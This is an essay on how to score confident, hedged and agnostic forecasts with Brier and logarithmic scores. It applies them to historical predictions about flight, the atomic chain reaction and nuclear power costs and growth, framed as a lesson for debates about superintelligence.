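# Confident and hedged early predictions about new technologies: which were more accurate, and what the record implies for superintelligence

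## What makes a forecast confident or hedged, and how to score it

People disagree about what a new technology will do and about how sure anyone can be. Some state flatly what will happen, some give guarded estimates, and some hold that nobody can know. All three attitudes appear in early forecasts about flight, atomic energy, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists splice together from different organisms) and the internet, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts. The same attitudes now divide the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers are almost certain that it would bring catastrophe and others are almost certain that it would not, but no superintelligence exists to check them against. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*,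 observed that arguments for the danger of advanced AI are themselves predictions, so it matters how reliable predictions in that field are. Although the record on older technologies cannot settle what superintelligence would do, it can show how often people who were sure about a new technology were right, and whether more guarded people did better.

### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a newspaper in 1960 asks four people about the videophone, a telephone with a screen. The first says that more than half of American homes will certainly have one by 1980. This is a confident forecast, meaning a claim stated as certain or nearly so, or with a probability near 0 or 1. Saying that this certainly won't happen would be just as confident. The second person puts the chance at 30%. This is a hedged forecast, meaning one with a middling probability, a range or explicit conditions, and anyone can still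 score it in 1980. The third person is an agnostic, who says nobody can usefully predict what families will want in twenty years. The fourth says the videophone is certain to change the way Americans live. This is a vague forecast, because even though it sounds sure, its wording is too loose for anyone to mark it right or wrong.

A vague forecast can sound just like a confident or cautious one, but it differs in that no outcome would count against its author. For example, someone who predicts that life will change can't be proved wrong, but someone who gives a 30% chance that most households will buy a videophone will get a worse score if they do.

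We score an agnostic by assuming an even split over the possible outcomes, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question. Many agnostics would reject that number, with some justification, because the split depends on how the questioner divides up the outcomes. If the newspaper offers three answers (fewer than a tenth of homes, between a tenth and a half, or more than half), an even split puts only 33% on "more than half". The 50% is best treated as a fixed baseline for judging other forecasters, rather than as anyone's belief.

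### Five things a forecast can be about

The newspaper asked how many homes would own a videophone. It could have asked other things, and a person who is right about one of them may be badly wrong about the next:

- whether the technology is possible (can a telephone line carry a moving picture at all?)
- when it arrives (will a company have one on sale by 1970?)
- how far it spreads and at what cost (how many homes will have one, and for how many dollars a month?)
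- what it does to society (will it put an end to business travel?)
- what harm it does (will strangers use it to spy on families?)

Some forecasts are much easier to settle than others. One working machine refutes the claim that a technology is impossible, but repeated failures don't quite refute the claim that it is possible. Forecasts of dates, quantities and prices are the simplest to check, while forecasts about society tend to be vague. A warning of harm may prompt people to prevent it, and this kind of self-defeating forecast is hard to tell from a false alarm afterwards.

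Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types: timelines and outcomes, scenarios (if one thing happens, another will follow), plans (this method would achieve that goal) and general statements about the field's problems. A scenario can be scored only if its condition comes true. "If someone builds a superintelligence, it will do such and such" is a scenario, so it can't be scored until someone builds one.

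### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Comparing forecasters by counting their hits and misses leaves out how confident they were. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the count reflects only which side of a threshold each forecast falls on. With the threshold at 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit for the same event.

The standard remedy comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened. In its modern form, the Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier added the squared gaps for both outcomes, so scores in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2 instead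 of 0 to 1.) By 1980 hardly any American home had a videophone, so y is 0. If "no doubt about it" means 99%, the confident forecaster scores 0.98, the hedged one at 30% scores 0.09, and the agnostic at 50% scores 0.25, as they would whatever happened.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the agnostic scores 0.69, the hedged forecaster 0.36 and the confident one 4.6. A forecaster who had given 100% to the wrong outcome would receive an infinite penalty, which later successes could not offset.

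Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules. By the definition in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, this means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they truly believe, and by stating nothing else. For the Brier score the reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected penalty is

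q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The remaining term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and feigning doubt both worsen the score on average.

Some reasonable-looking penalties reward exaggeration. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes 72.5% and reports it expects a penalty of about 0.40, but can cut it to 0.275 by claiming 100%. Under this rule, anyone whose belief isn't exactly 50% expects the smallest penalty by claiming certainty.

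### Beating the agnostic

A forecaster who attaches 95% to every prediction gets a Brier score of 0.0025 for each hit and 0.9025 for each miss. If a fraction r of the predictions comes true, the average is 0.9025 − 0.9r, which is below the agnostic's 0.25 only when r is above 72.5%. The algebra above gives the same threshold, because the forecaster whose stated probability is nearer the true frequency scores better, and 72.5% is halfway between 50% and 95%. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster has to be right about 78% of the time to beat the agnostic. The table gives the break-even points for other levels of confidence.

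| Probability stated every time | Brier penalty for a miss | Hit rate needed to beat 50% (Brier) | Logarithmic penalty for a miss | Hit rate needed to beat 50% (logarithmic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.36 | 55% | 0.92 | 55% |
| 75% | 0.56 | 62.5% | 1.39 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 70% | 2.30 | 73% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 72.5% | 3.00 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 74.5% | 4.61 | 85% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 75% | infinite | 100% |

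These are fairly low bars. Someone who makes a hundred predictions at 95% confidence should expect about five misses, but could miss 27 times and still beat the agnostic on the Brier score, or 21 times on the logarithmic score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores rank a forecaster who says 95% and an agnostic who always says 50% differently when the first forecaster is right between 72.5% and 78% of the time. At 75%, that forecaster has a better Brier score than the agnostic (0.23 against 0.25, where lower is better) but a worse logarithmic score (0.79 against 0.69). Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the purpose.

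The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses the example of an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. On the Brier score, a forecaster who calls the event impossible will on average beat one who says 3 in 1,000, because zero is closer to the true probability. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said "impossible" would get an infinitely bad score if the event happened even once. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone was right to dismiss the danger of an unlikely disaster.

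An agnostic who always says 50% can also be easy to beat. Brier advised a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another to state the base rate, which is how often such outcomes have happened in comparable past cases. In the paper's example, it rained on three days out of ten. Saying 30% every day scores 0.21 on the modern scale, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. If only one in ten bold claims about new technologies came true, a person who answered "10%" to all of them would score 0.09 without knowing anything about any of the technologies.

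### Being as confident as the evidence allows

The forecaster who says 95% and is right 72.5% of the time scores 0.25, the same as the agnostic. Saying 72.5% each time would have improved the score to 0.725 × 0.275, or about 0.20. So a confident forecaster can beat the agnostic and still be far too confident, which makes beating the agnostic an easier test than being as confident as the evidence allows.

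Calibration and resolution separate what this forecaster did well from what went wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 95% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 95% likely will happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster who gives the base rate every time can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution.

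The Brier score can be split to measure both calibration and resolution. According to *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the loss from poor calibration is the difference between the forecasts' original score and their score after the stated probabilities are corrected to match the observed frequencies. Resolution is the difference between the score of those corrected forecasts and that of a reference forecast, such as the base rate. If half the yes-or-no questions turn out yes and the 95% forecaster picks the right side 72.5% of the time, that skill lowers the score by about 0.05 relative to the agnostic's, but overconfidence raises it by the same amount, so the two forecasters tie.

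Zhu and Ebert, in a guide for weather forecasters, explain that a statistical correction can in principle always fix poor calibration but cannot improve resolution. If confident forecasters picked the right side more often than chance but were overconfident, a sensible reader would keep the direction of their forecasts and make their probabilities less extreme. If they picked no better than chance, even the direction of their forecasts is uninformative.

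It takes many forecasts to measure whether someone is calibrated, so one famous prediction about one technology is not enough. Twenty people who made the same prediction add less evidence than they seem to, because a single outcome makes all of them right or all of them wrong. Forecasting tournaments collect many forecasts from each person, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, and the people with the best records in them are known as superforecasters.

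### Reading forecasts that carry no number

Most historical forecasters gave no probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists this among several obstacles. Any probability that a later reader assigns to a forecaster's words is a judgement that can determine the result.

The score of a forecast made in words depends on what probability the words are taken to mean. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled that he had meant odds of about 65%, while a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast's Brier score (its squared error, where lower is better) is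 0.04 at 20%, 0.42 at 65% and 0.64 at 80%. An agnostic forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the estimate did better or worse than that depending on the reading.

Kent's remedy was a table, never officially adopted, that gave each phrase a fixed meaning. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. He reserved "possible", used without modifiers, for important matters on which nobody could estimate the odds, which is close to the agnostic position.

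Later surveys suggest that readers agree fairly well on what strong words mean. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "almost certain" between 90% and 98%, and "likely" between 65% and 75%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled human ratings from studies going back to 1967 and got 99% for "definite", 85% for "very likely", 66% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". By these figures, a sceptic who called a new machine "unlikely" was making a stronger claim (80% against) than an enthusiast who called it "likely" (66% in favour). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports about the same difference in strength between the two words in an older synthesis of 20 studies.

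"Possible" is the troublesome word because readers in that older synthesis split between values near zero and values near 50%, so the average reading of about 37% describes few of them. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski collected answers from more than 5,000 people and found the widest spread for "realistic possibility".

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a more disciplined way to supply the missing numbers. Several people read the whole document and write down the probability that the text conveys, setting aside their own beliefs. The researchers average those figures, and other people who have not seen the document judge whether the event happened. Readers inferred less than 100% from flat assertions. For example, one estimate stated without qualification that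 Syria continued to provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists, and three readers inferred probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70% that it would do so in the period ahead.

A reader who knows the outcome may interpret a forecast to fit it. Lehner and colleagues compared readings from before and after the events and found no sign that hindsight had made the forecasts look more accurate. This is only partly reassuring, because their documents were only a few years old. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that readers' own opinions slightly influenced the probabilities they inferred. The two fell on the same side of the average reading 61% of the time. The paper also gives a practical test for vagueness. If readers infer widely different probabilities from a text, it made no meaningful forecast.

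This report scores the words as a reader of the time would have understood them, and notes where another reading changes the result. It gives little weight to forecasters' later explanations, because people tend to remember a "fair chance" as high if the event happened and low if it did not. For the same reason, it counts only forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The predicted event also needs careful interpretation. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without making an opponent's claim stronger or an ally's weaker than it was. One of their examples is a proof, which sounds like an argument against AI, that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

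For confident forecasts, the exact number matters little on the Brier score. Whether "almost certain" meant 90% or 98%, the penalty is at most 0.01 for a hit and between 0.81 and 0.96 for a miss. The logarithmic score is more sensitive, with a penalty for a miss of 2.3 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%. The choice of number matters more for phrases such as "may well" and "serious possibility", because fair readings can differ enough to put the same forecaster either ahead of or behind the agnostic.

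## Whether flight and atomic energy were possible

The best-known failed forecasts about technology are denials that something was possible. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine dropped into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* editorial "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" guessed that a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years". Later that month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb asked in the magazine *The Independent* whether engineers would have to accept flight as a problem "with which man can never cope". Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flight on 17 December.

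Both denials appeared in print before the event, and both score badly. The editorial's number was a joke, but it implied almost no chance of flight within a few years. If we read that as 1%, the Brier score is 0.98. Newcomb put his denial more softly, as a question. If it meant "unlikely", or about 20%, the score is 0.64, still far worse than the 0.25 for an agnostic forecast of 50%.

Wilbur Wright's forecast is weaker evidence. In a 1908 speech, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes at the start of *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Wright said he had told Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The evidence for the remark is Wright's own account seven years later, when he was famous for having proved it wrong. He also kept building gliders after 1901, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that flight was fifty years away.

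### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from atoms were moonshine. The surviving versions of the sentence differ, and they don't all make the same claim:

- The reporter for the journal *Nature*, in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), described expectations of power from transmuting atoms as "the merest moonshine".
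- In the wording that Badash, Hodes and Tiddens quote in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), Rutherford spoke only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".
- In a 1939 biography, which the editors of Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote, Rutherford says that commercially useful control of atomic energy is something "we are not likely ever" to achieve.
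- Readers in New Zealand learned from the *Otago Daily Times*' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The heading was "A theory exploded".

The version about present knowledge was true. In 1932 Rutherford's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit. Even with protons of 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenter would put in more than 100,000 times the energy released. The "not likely ever" version is a forecast. Read as a 20% probability, it scores 0.64, because reactors eventually supplied commercial power. The *Nature* wording, if it means a probability near zero, scores close to 1, the worst possible score.

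Rutherford's other remarks suggest that he was sceptical but not certain. According to Badash and colleagues, he wrote to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old, and that he slept soundly. But around 1930 he sought out Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy.

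Many of his peers were at least as negative, including three who had won the Nobel Prize in physics. The American physicist Robert Millikan was convinced that the creator had built "foolproof elements" into nature that kept people from doing it titanic damage. When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a newspaper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

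### The people who said yes

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, was the most persistent believer in atomic energy. During the First World War he wrote that radioactive elements gave out nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had obtained from the same weight of matter. He estimated that a pound of matter held the equivalent of 150 tons of dynamite. He conceded that nobody knew how to release this energy at will, but added "not yet".

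H. G. Wells turned the idea into a novel, *The World Set Free*, which he wrote in 1913 and dedicated to one of Soddy's books. In the first chapter, a scientist learns to induce radioactivity in heavy elements in 1933, and practical use follows in 1953. Wells also described a world war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. The real dates were close. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity in 1934, a reactor first generated electricity in 1951, and the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945.

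Neither man knew a mechanism, so they may just have been lucky. They had excellent grounds for believing that the energy existed, but little more than confidence in scientific progress for believing that somebody would find a way to release it quickly. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had found in 1903 that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings, and Soddy could work out how much energy the atoms gave up as they decayed. Soddy also knew what was missing for a quick release, pointing out that in a chemical explosive one disrupted molecule sets off the next, and that radioactive atoms do not do this.

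In 1922 the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He was right about the energy, and hydrogen bombs have since released it, but more than a century later no power station sells electricity from fusion. People who knew the energy was there still had very little idea when, or how usefully, anyone would get it out. In 1903 Frederick Soddy described the earth as a store of explosives, possibly awaiting a detonator that would return it to chaos, but nothing learned since supports that fear.

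My reading would therefore give Soddy credit for a belief well above zero, perhaps above one half, but not for certainty.

 

Wells deserves less credit for his dates, since he gave no reason for choosing 1933. His novel also adds little independent evidence, because he had taken the science from Soddy. The most accurate forecast of the period was conditional. When an interviewer asked the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he answered that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if someone found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

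### What a chain reaction needs

Landau was describing a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without the nucleus's positive charge repelling it. Suppose it splits the nucleus and releases two new neutrons. Each can split another nucleus, which gives four neutrons, then eight, and so on. After eighty doublings, the latest generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In practice, some neutrons escape and other materials absorb some, so the reaction sustains itself only if each split leads, on average, to at least one more, which requires a large enough lump of the right element.

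The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He recalled in his *Reminiscences* that he read about Rutherford's speech, went for a walk, and had the idea as he crossed Southampton Row. He did not know which element could sustain the reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium because physicists were using an incorrect mass for helium. He thought of testing all 92 elements one by one, but could not raise the £2,000 he wanted for the work.

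Szilard's letters at the time were guarded, though people often remember him as certain from the start. In March 1934 he sent pages of Wells's novel to Sir Hugo Hirst of the General Electric Company, commenting that "all this is moonshine" but that the writers' forecast of industrial uses might still prove more accurate than the scientists'. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he couldn't make it work.

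That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Everyone had missed this process, called fission. Szilard heard of it in January and reasoned that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and should emit some. He telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his withdrawal. In March 1939, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, teams in New York and Paris confirmed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

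### Scoring the forecasts of 1939

Before those measurements, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to see Enrico Fermi, who had said "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi told them there was a "remote possibility" of one. When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, so the outcome is scored as 1.

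| Forecast of a chain reaction | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain denial | 0% | 1.00 | infinite |
| Fermi's "remote possibility" | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| "Almost certain", on Kent's scale | 93% | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Near-certainty, as people attribute it to Szilard | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Lower is better on both scores, so the confident believer does best by a wide margin, and Fermi does worse than the agnostic. But one event can't show that Fermi was badly calibrated. His logarithmic score is also far better than that of someone who ruled the reaction out. He also acted differently from such a person, setting up his own experiment to look for the neutrons.

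The table makes Szilard look better than the evidence warrants. The account of his conversation with Fermi comes from his own recollections, which his wife taped around 1960, and even in those he did not claim to have been sure. He said that Fermi thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it can apply even when the outcome is unlikely.

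The letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in August 1939, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, described a chain reaction in the immediate future as "almost certain" and bombs as "much less certain". Szilard, whom people remember as the confident forecaster, hedged on the technical question that October. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), he told a government adviser that nobody could forecast success with "any degree of assurance", because nobody had accurately measured how many slow neutrons carbon absorbs. If it absorbed many, he wrote, a pile of uranium and graphite would fail. If it absorbed very few, the pile looked very promising, and for values in between someone would have to build it to find out.

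### What Ord and Yudkowsky concluded, and Aird's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord used these cases in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue that when eminent scientists call a technology impossible or remote, we have reason to doubt it, but not to "bet our lives against it". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues from the same cases that a technology can look decades away to nearly everyone until shortly before it exists. Yudkowsky added that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

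In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agreed with much of this but doubted the evidence. He argued that Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong, so the invention that followed was not a coincidence. Rutherford may also have been hiding his real view to keep a possible weapon secret, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a footnote. Fermi's 10% was not clearly a mistake. Wright's remark was private, and he might have invented it, misremembered it or made it in a moment of frustration. Governments had kept the wartime work on the bomb secret, so the public's surprise at Hiroshima is weak evidence about technologies that people develop in the open.

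The evidence on Rutherford's candour is mixed. His approach to Hankey fits the idea that he saw a military use. His private letter about sleeping soundly counts against it, because he had no reason to mislead an old friend.

Aird's most important objection applies even if every story is true. There are only four cases, and Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose them because they supported their point. If scientists had made a thousand confident denials and 99% were right, the ten wrong ones would still be more than enough for a list of famous blunders. The list would look much the same if 99% had been wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such denials are wrong.

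Adding more quotations from the history of atomic energy would not solve this, because atomic energy worked. Badash and colleagues collected forecasts on both sides from four decades, and they did so to explain the reaction to fission, not to argue about experts. But when a technology worked, everyone who said it was impossible was wrong and everyone who said it was possible was right, so a fair test must also include technologies that nobody managed to build.

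One reader argued in reply to Aird that Rutherford's influence on Szilard makes matters worse for experts, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt Szilard's discovery. If confident denials regularly provoked people into disproving them, they would be least reliable on the questions that mattered most. Aird accepted part of this but doubted that forecasts backfire in general.

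Another reader, discussing Fermi's 10%, argued that a correct estimate that sounds like "no" does as much harm as a wrong one to someone who has to act on it. If experts who privately believe 10% tend to say "remote", the public can't learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird answered that a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did, and that this fixes bad communication but not bad estimation. He is right about the remedy, but most people who hear an expert's forecast never get to ask. The same reader noted that even at 10%, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one, though the facts that would settle the matter were not yet available to him.

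A further reply defended the use of a few chosen examples. If there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did. That rate is high enough to matter when the stakes are very large. The argument supports Ord's advice not to bet our lives on a denial, but it doesn't support treating a denial as evidence that the technology is coming.

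### Mistaking ignorance for distance

Muehlhauser offered an explanation for such denials. The scientists he talked to would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then state confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser thought that Wright had made this mistake in 1901. Wright could not see how to solve the problem, and he took this as evidence that the solution was far off. Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is should widen the range of possible dates in both directions.

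Muehlhauser also suspected a double standard. Doubting that a machine will arrive soon feels like scientific caution, but so does saying that it won't arrive for fifty years, even though that is a confident forecast. A commenter added that scientists face social penalties for promising too much and almost none for wrongly dismissing a technology.

Muehlhauser first accused these scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could know that without counting the pessimistic forecasts that came true, and he withdrew the accusation. He kept the narrower criticism that it is inconsistent to claim to know little about the future while being sure a technology is at least fifty years away.

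Some confident claims that something is impossible are sound. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, and engineers can calculate that no available engine comes near the speed of light. Rutherford had a correct argument of this kind against getting power by firing protons at nuclei, but he had none against using neutrons. Landau had noticed the difference by 1934.

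## What nuclear power would cost and how fast it would grow

Once reactors worked, the debate shifted to what atomic power would cost and how much of it the world would build. The believers did much worse on these questions, and many were badly wrong about both.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a far longer human lifespan. He called all this "not too much to expect", which sounds like "probable", or about 75% on Kent's scale. Home electricity is still metered, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

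Strauss was much more likely predicting power from fission than from fusion, although defenders of the nuclear industry have argued the opposite. He was championing a secret fusion programme at the time and could not mention it. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checked the industry defenders' claim in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The speech and his staff's suggestions for it dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction, adding that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock also notes that Strauss was speaking for himself, since he told the same audience that a serious government body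 should not make predictions.

The mathematician John von Neumann, another member of the AEC, was more careful. He wrote in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that within a few decades energy "may be free", like "the unmetered air". If "may" meant about 37%, the average reading of "possible", his prediction scores 0.14, better than the agnostic's. But a few pages later he listed "free energy" among the developments to come, with no "may" attached. His reasoning also depended on engineers finding a more direct way to make electricity from reactors than boiling water for steam turbines, which commercial nuclear plants still do.

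His most confident claim was that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would "undoubtedly" make reactors far more economical than those of 1955. He was right, and by the mid-1960s utilities were ordering reactors as commercial plants.

### Cheap fuel and expensive reactors

The electricity industry rejected Strauss's phrase almost at once. According to Wellock, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". Both denials were also confident, and they were correct.

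Economists had already made the same point in a study that Sam Schurr and Jacob Marschak led for the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950) examined how the new energy source would affect the world economy and found limited savings. A summary in the *Harvard Business Review*, *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), lists the industries that the team costed one by one, including aluminium, cement, bricks, flat glass, iron and steel, railways and home heating. It explains that the team was cautious because a large part of the cost was the capital tied up in the plant, not the uranium or thorium.

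In 1967 planners in the European Community expected a large new reactor to produce electricity for about 4.5 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent). Of this, 2.15 mills paid for building the plant, 1.70 for fuel, and 0.65 for operation, maintenance and insurance. Even with free fuel, the electricity would have cost 2.8 mills at the power station, before the cost of delivering it to customers. Tripling the construction cost would have raised the total to 8.8 mills.

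The enthusiasts were often right that nuclear fuel would be cheap, but fuel is only one part of the price of nuclear power, so they could still be wrong about the price. William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, predicted after Strauss's speech that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. Twenty years later, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), put nuclear fuel at no more than 4 mills per kilowatt-hour and fuel oil at 16.

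### The projections for the year 2000

Official forecasters gave numbers and did not promise free electricity. The numbers were usually for capacity, the most power that a country's reactors can produce at one time. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor. Goodman and Krymm expected the world to have 400 nuclear plants by 1980. At the end of 2000, the IAEA counted 438, with a total capacity of 351 GW.

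According to a 1967 forecast, nuclear capacity in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Muehlhauser cites it as an example of a forecast precise enough to check. The Community then had six members. Nuclear Engineering International's *Country averages as at end December 2000* gives 60,152 megawatts for France, 22,249 for Germany and 6,019 for Belgium. Italy had closed its reactors, Luxembourg never had any, and the Netherlands had one small one. The total is about 88,000 megawatts, so the forecast was 4.2 times the actual figure. Capacity still grew about 24-fold, or 11% a year for thirty years, compared with the almost 17% a year that the forecast required.

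The United States had 104 nuclear reactors with a total capacity of 98 GW in late 2003 (Bodansky 2004). It had the same number of reactors in 2000.

| Forecast for 2000 | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Community, 1967 | 370 | 88 | 4.2 |
| United States, AEC, December 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | 98 | 8.7 to 14.3 |
| World, AEC, December 1974 | 2,450 to 3,950 | 351 | 7.0 to 11.3 |
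| World, IAEA, 1975, most likely | 3,600 | 351 | 10.3 |
| World, IAEA, 1975, maximum | 5,300 | 351 | 15.1 |
| United States, official expectation before March 1979 | 340 | 98 | 3.5 |
| World, IAEA, 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 | 351 | 2.9 to 4.7 |

These ratios slightly overstate the error because reactors in 2000 ran for more of the year than the forecasters had assumed. Goodman and Krymm assumed that a reactor would produce 70% of its theoretical maximum, but the world's reactors produced about 80% in 2000. The IAEA's most likely figure was 10 times too high when measured in capacity and 9 times too high when measured in electricity.

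The forecasters predicted rapid growth even when they expressed doubts about nuclear power. In an introduction to a set of articles from about 1974, the IAEA wrote that the "euphoria of the 1950s" had given way to fears and doubts about nuclear energy's role. Its most likely figure for nuclear capacity in 2000 was about forty times the world's 1975 capacity.

### Why the numbers were too high

Goodman and Krymm expected their 3,600 GW to be close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. In 2000 reactors produced 2,448 terawatt-hours, about 16% of the world's electricity, so total production was about 15,300 terawatt-hours, or an average of 1,750 GW. If the world needed two gigawatts of capacity for every gigawatt of average output, it had about 3,500 GW in all. On that estimate, the forecast was about 2.6 times too high for total capacity and about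 4 times too high for nuclear power's share of that capacity. Multiplying the two errors gives the factor of 10.

The error in the total came from extrapolating demand. The *Seventh General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1964), from Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy agency, said that electricity use was doubling every ten years and showed no signs of slowing. Goodman and Krymm recall that before 1973 forecasters in general firmly believed that demand in industrial countries would keep growing by 7 or 8% a year for the rest of the century. French consumption grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s but by 3.5% a year between 1975 and 2000. Over 25 years, growth of 7.5% a year multiplies demand sixfold, while 3.5% multiplies it only 2.4 times.

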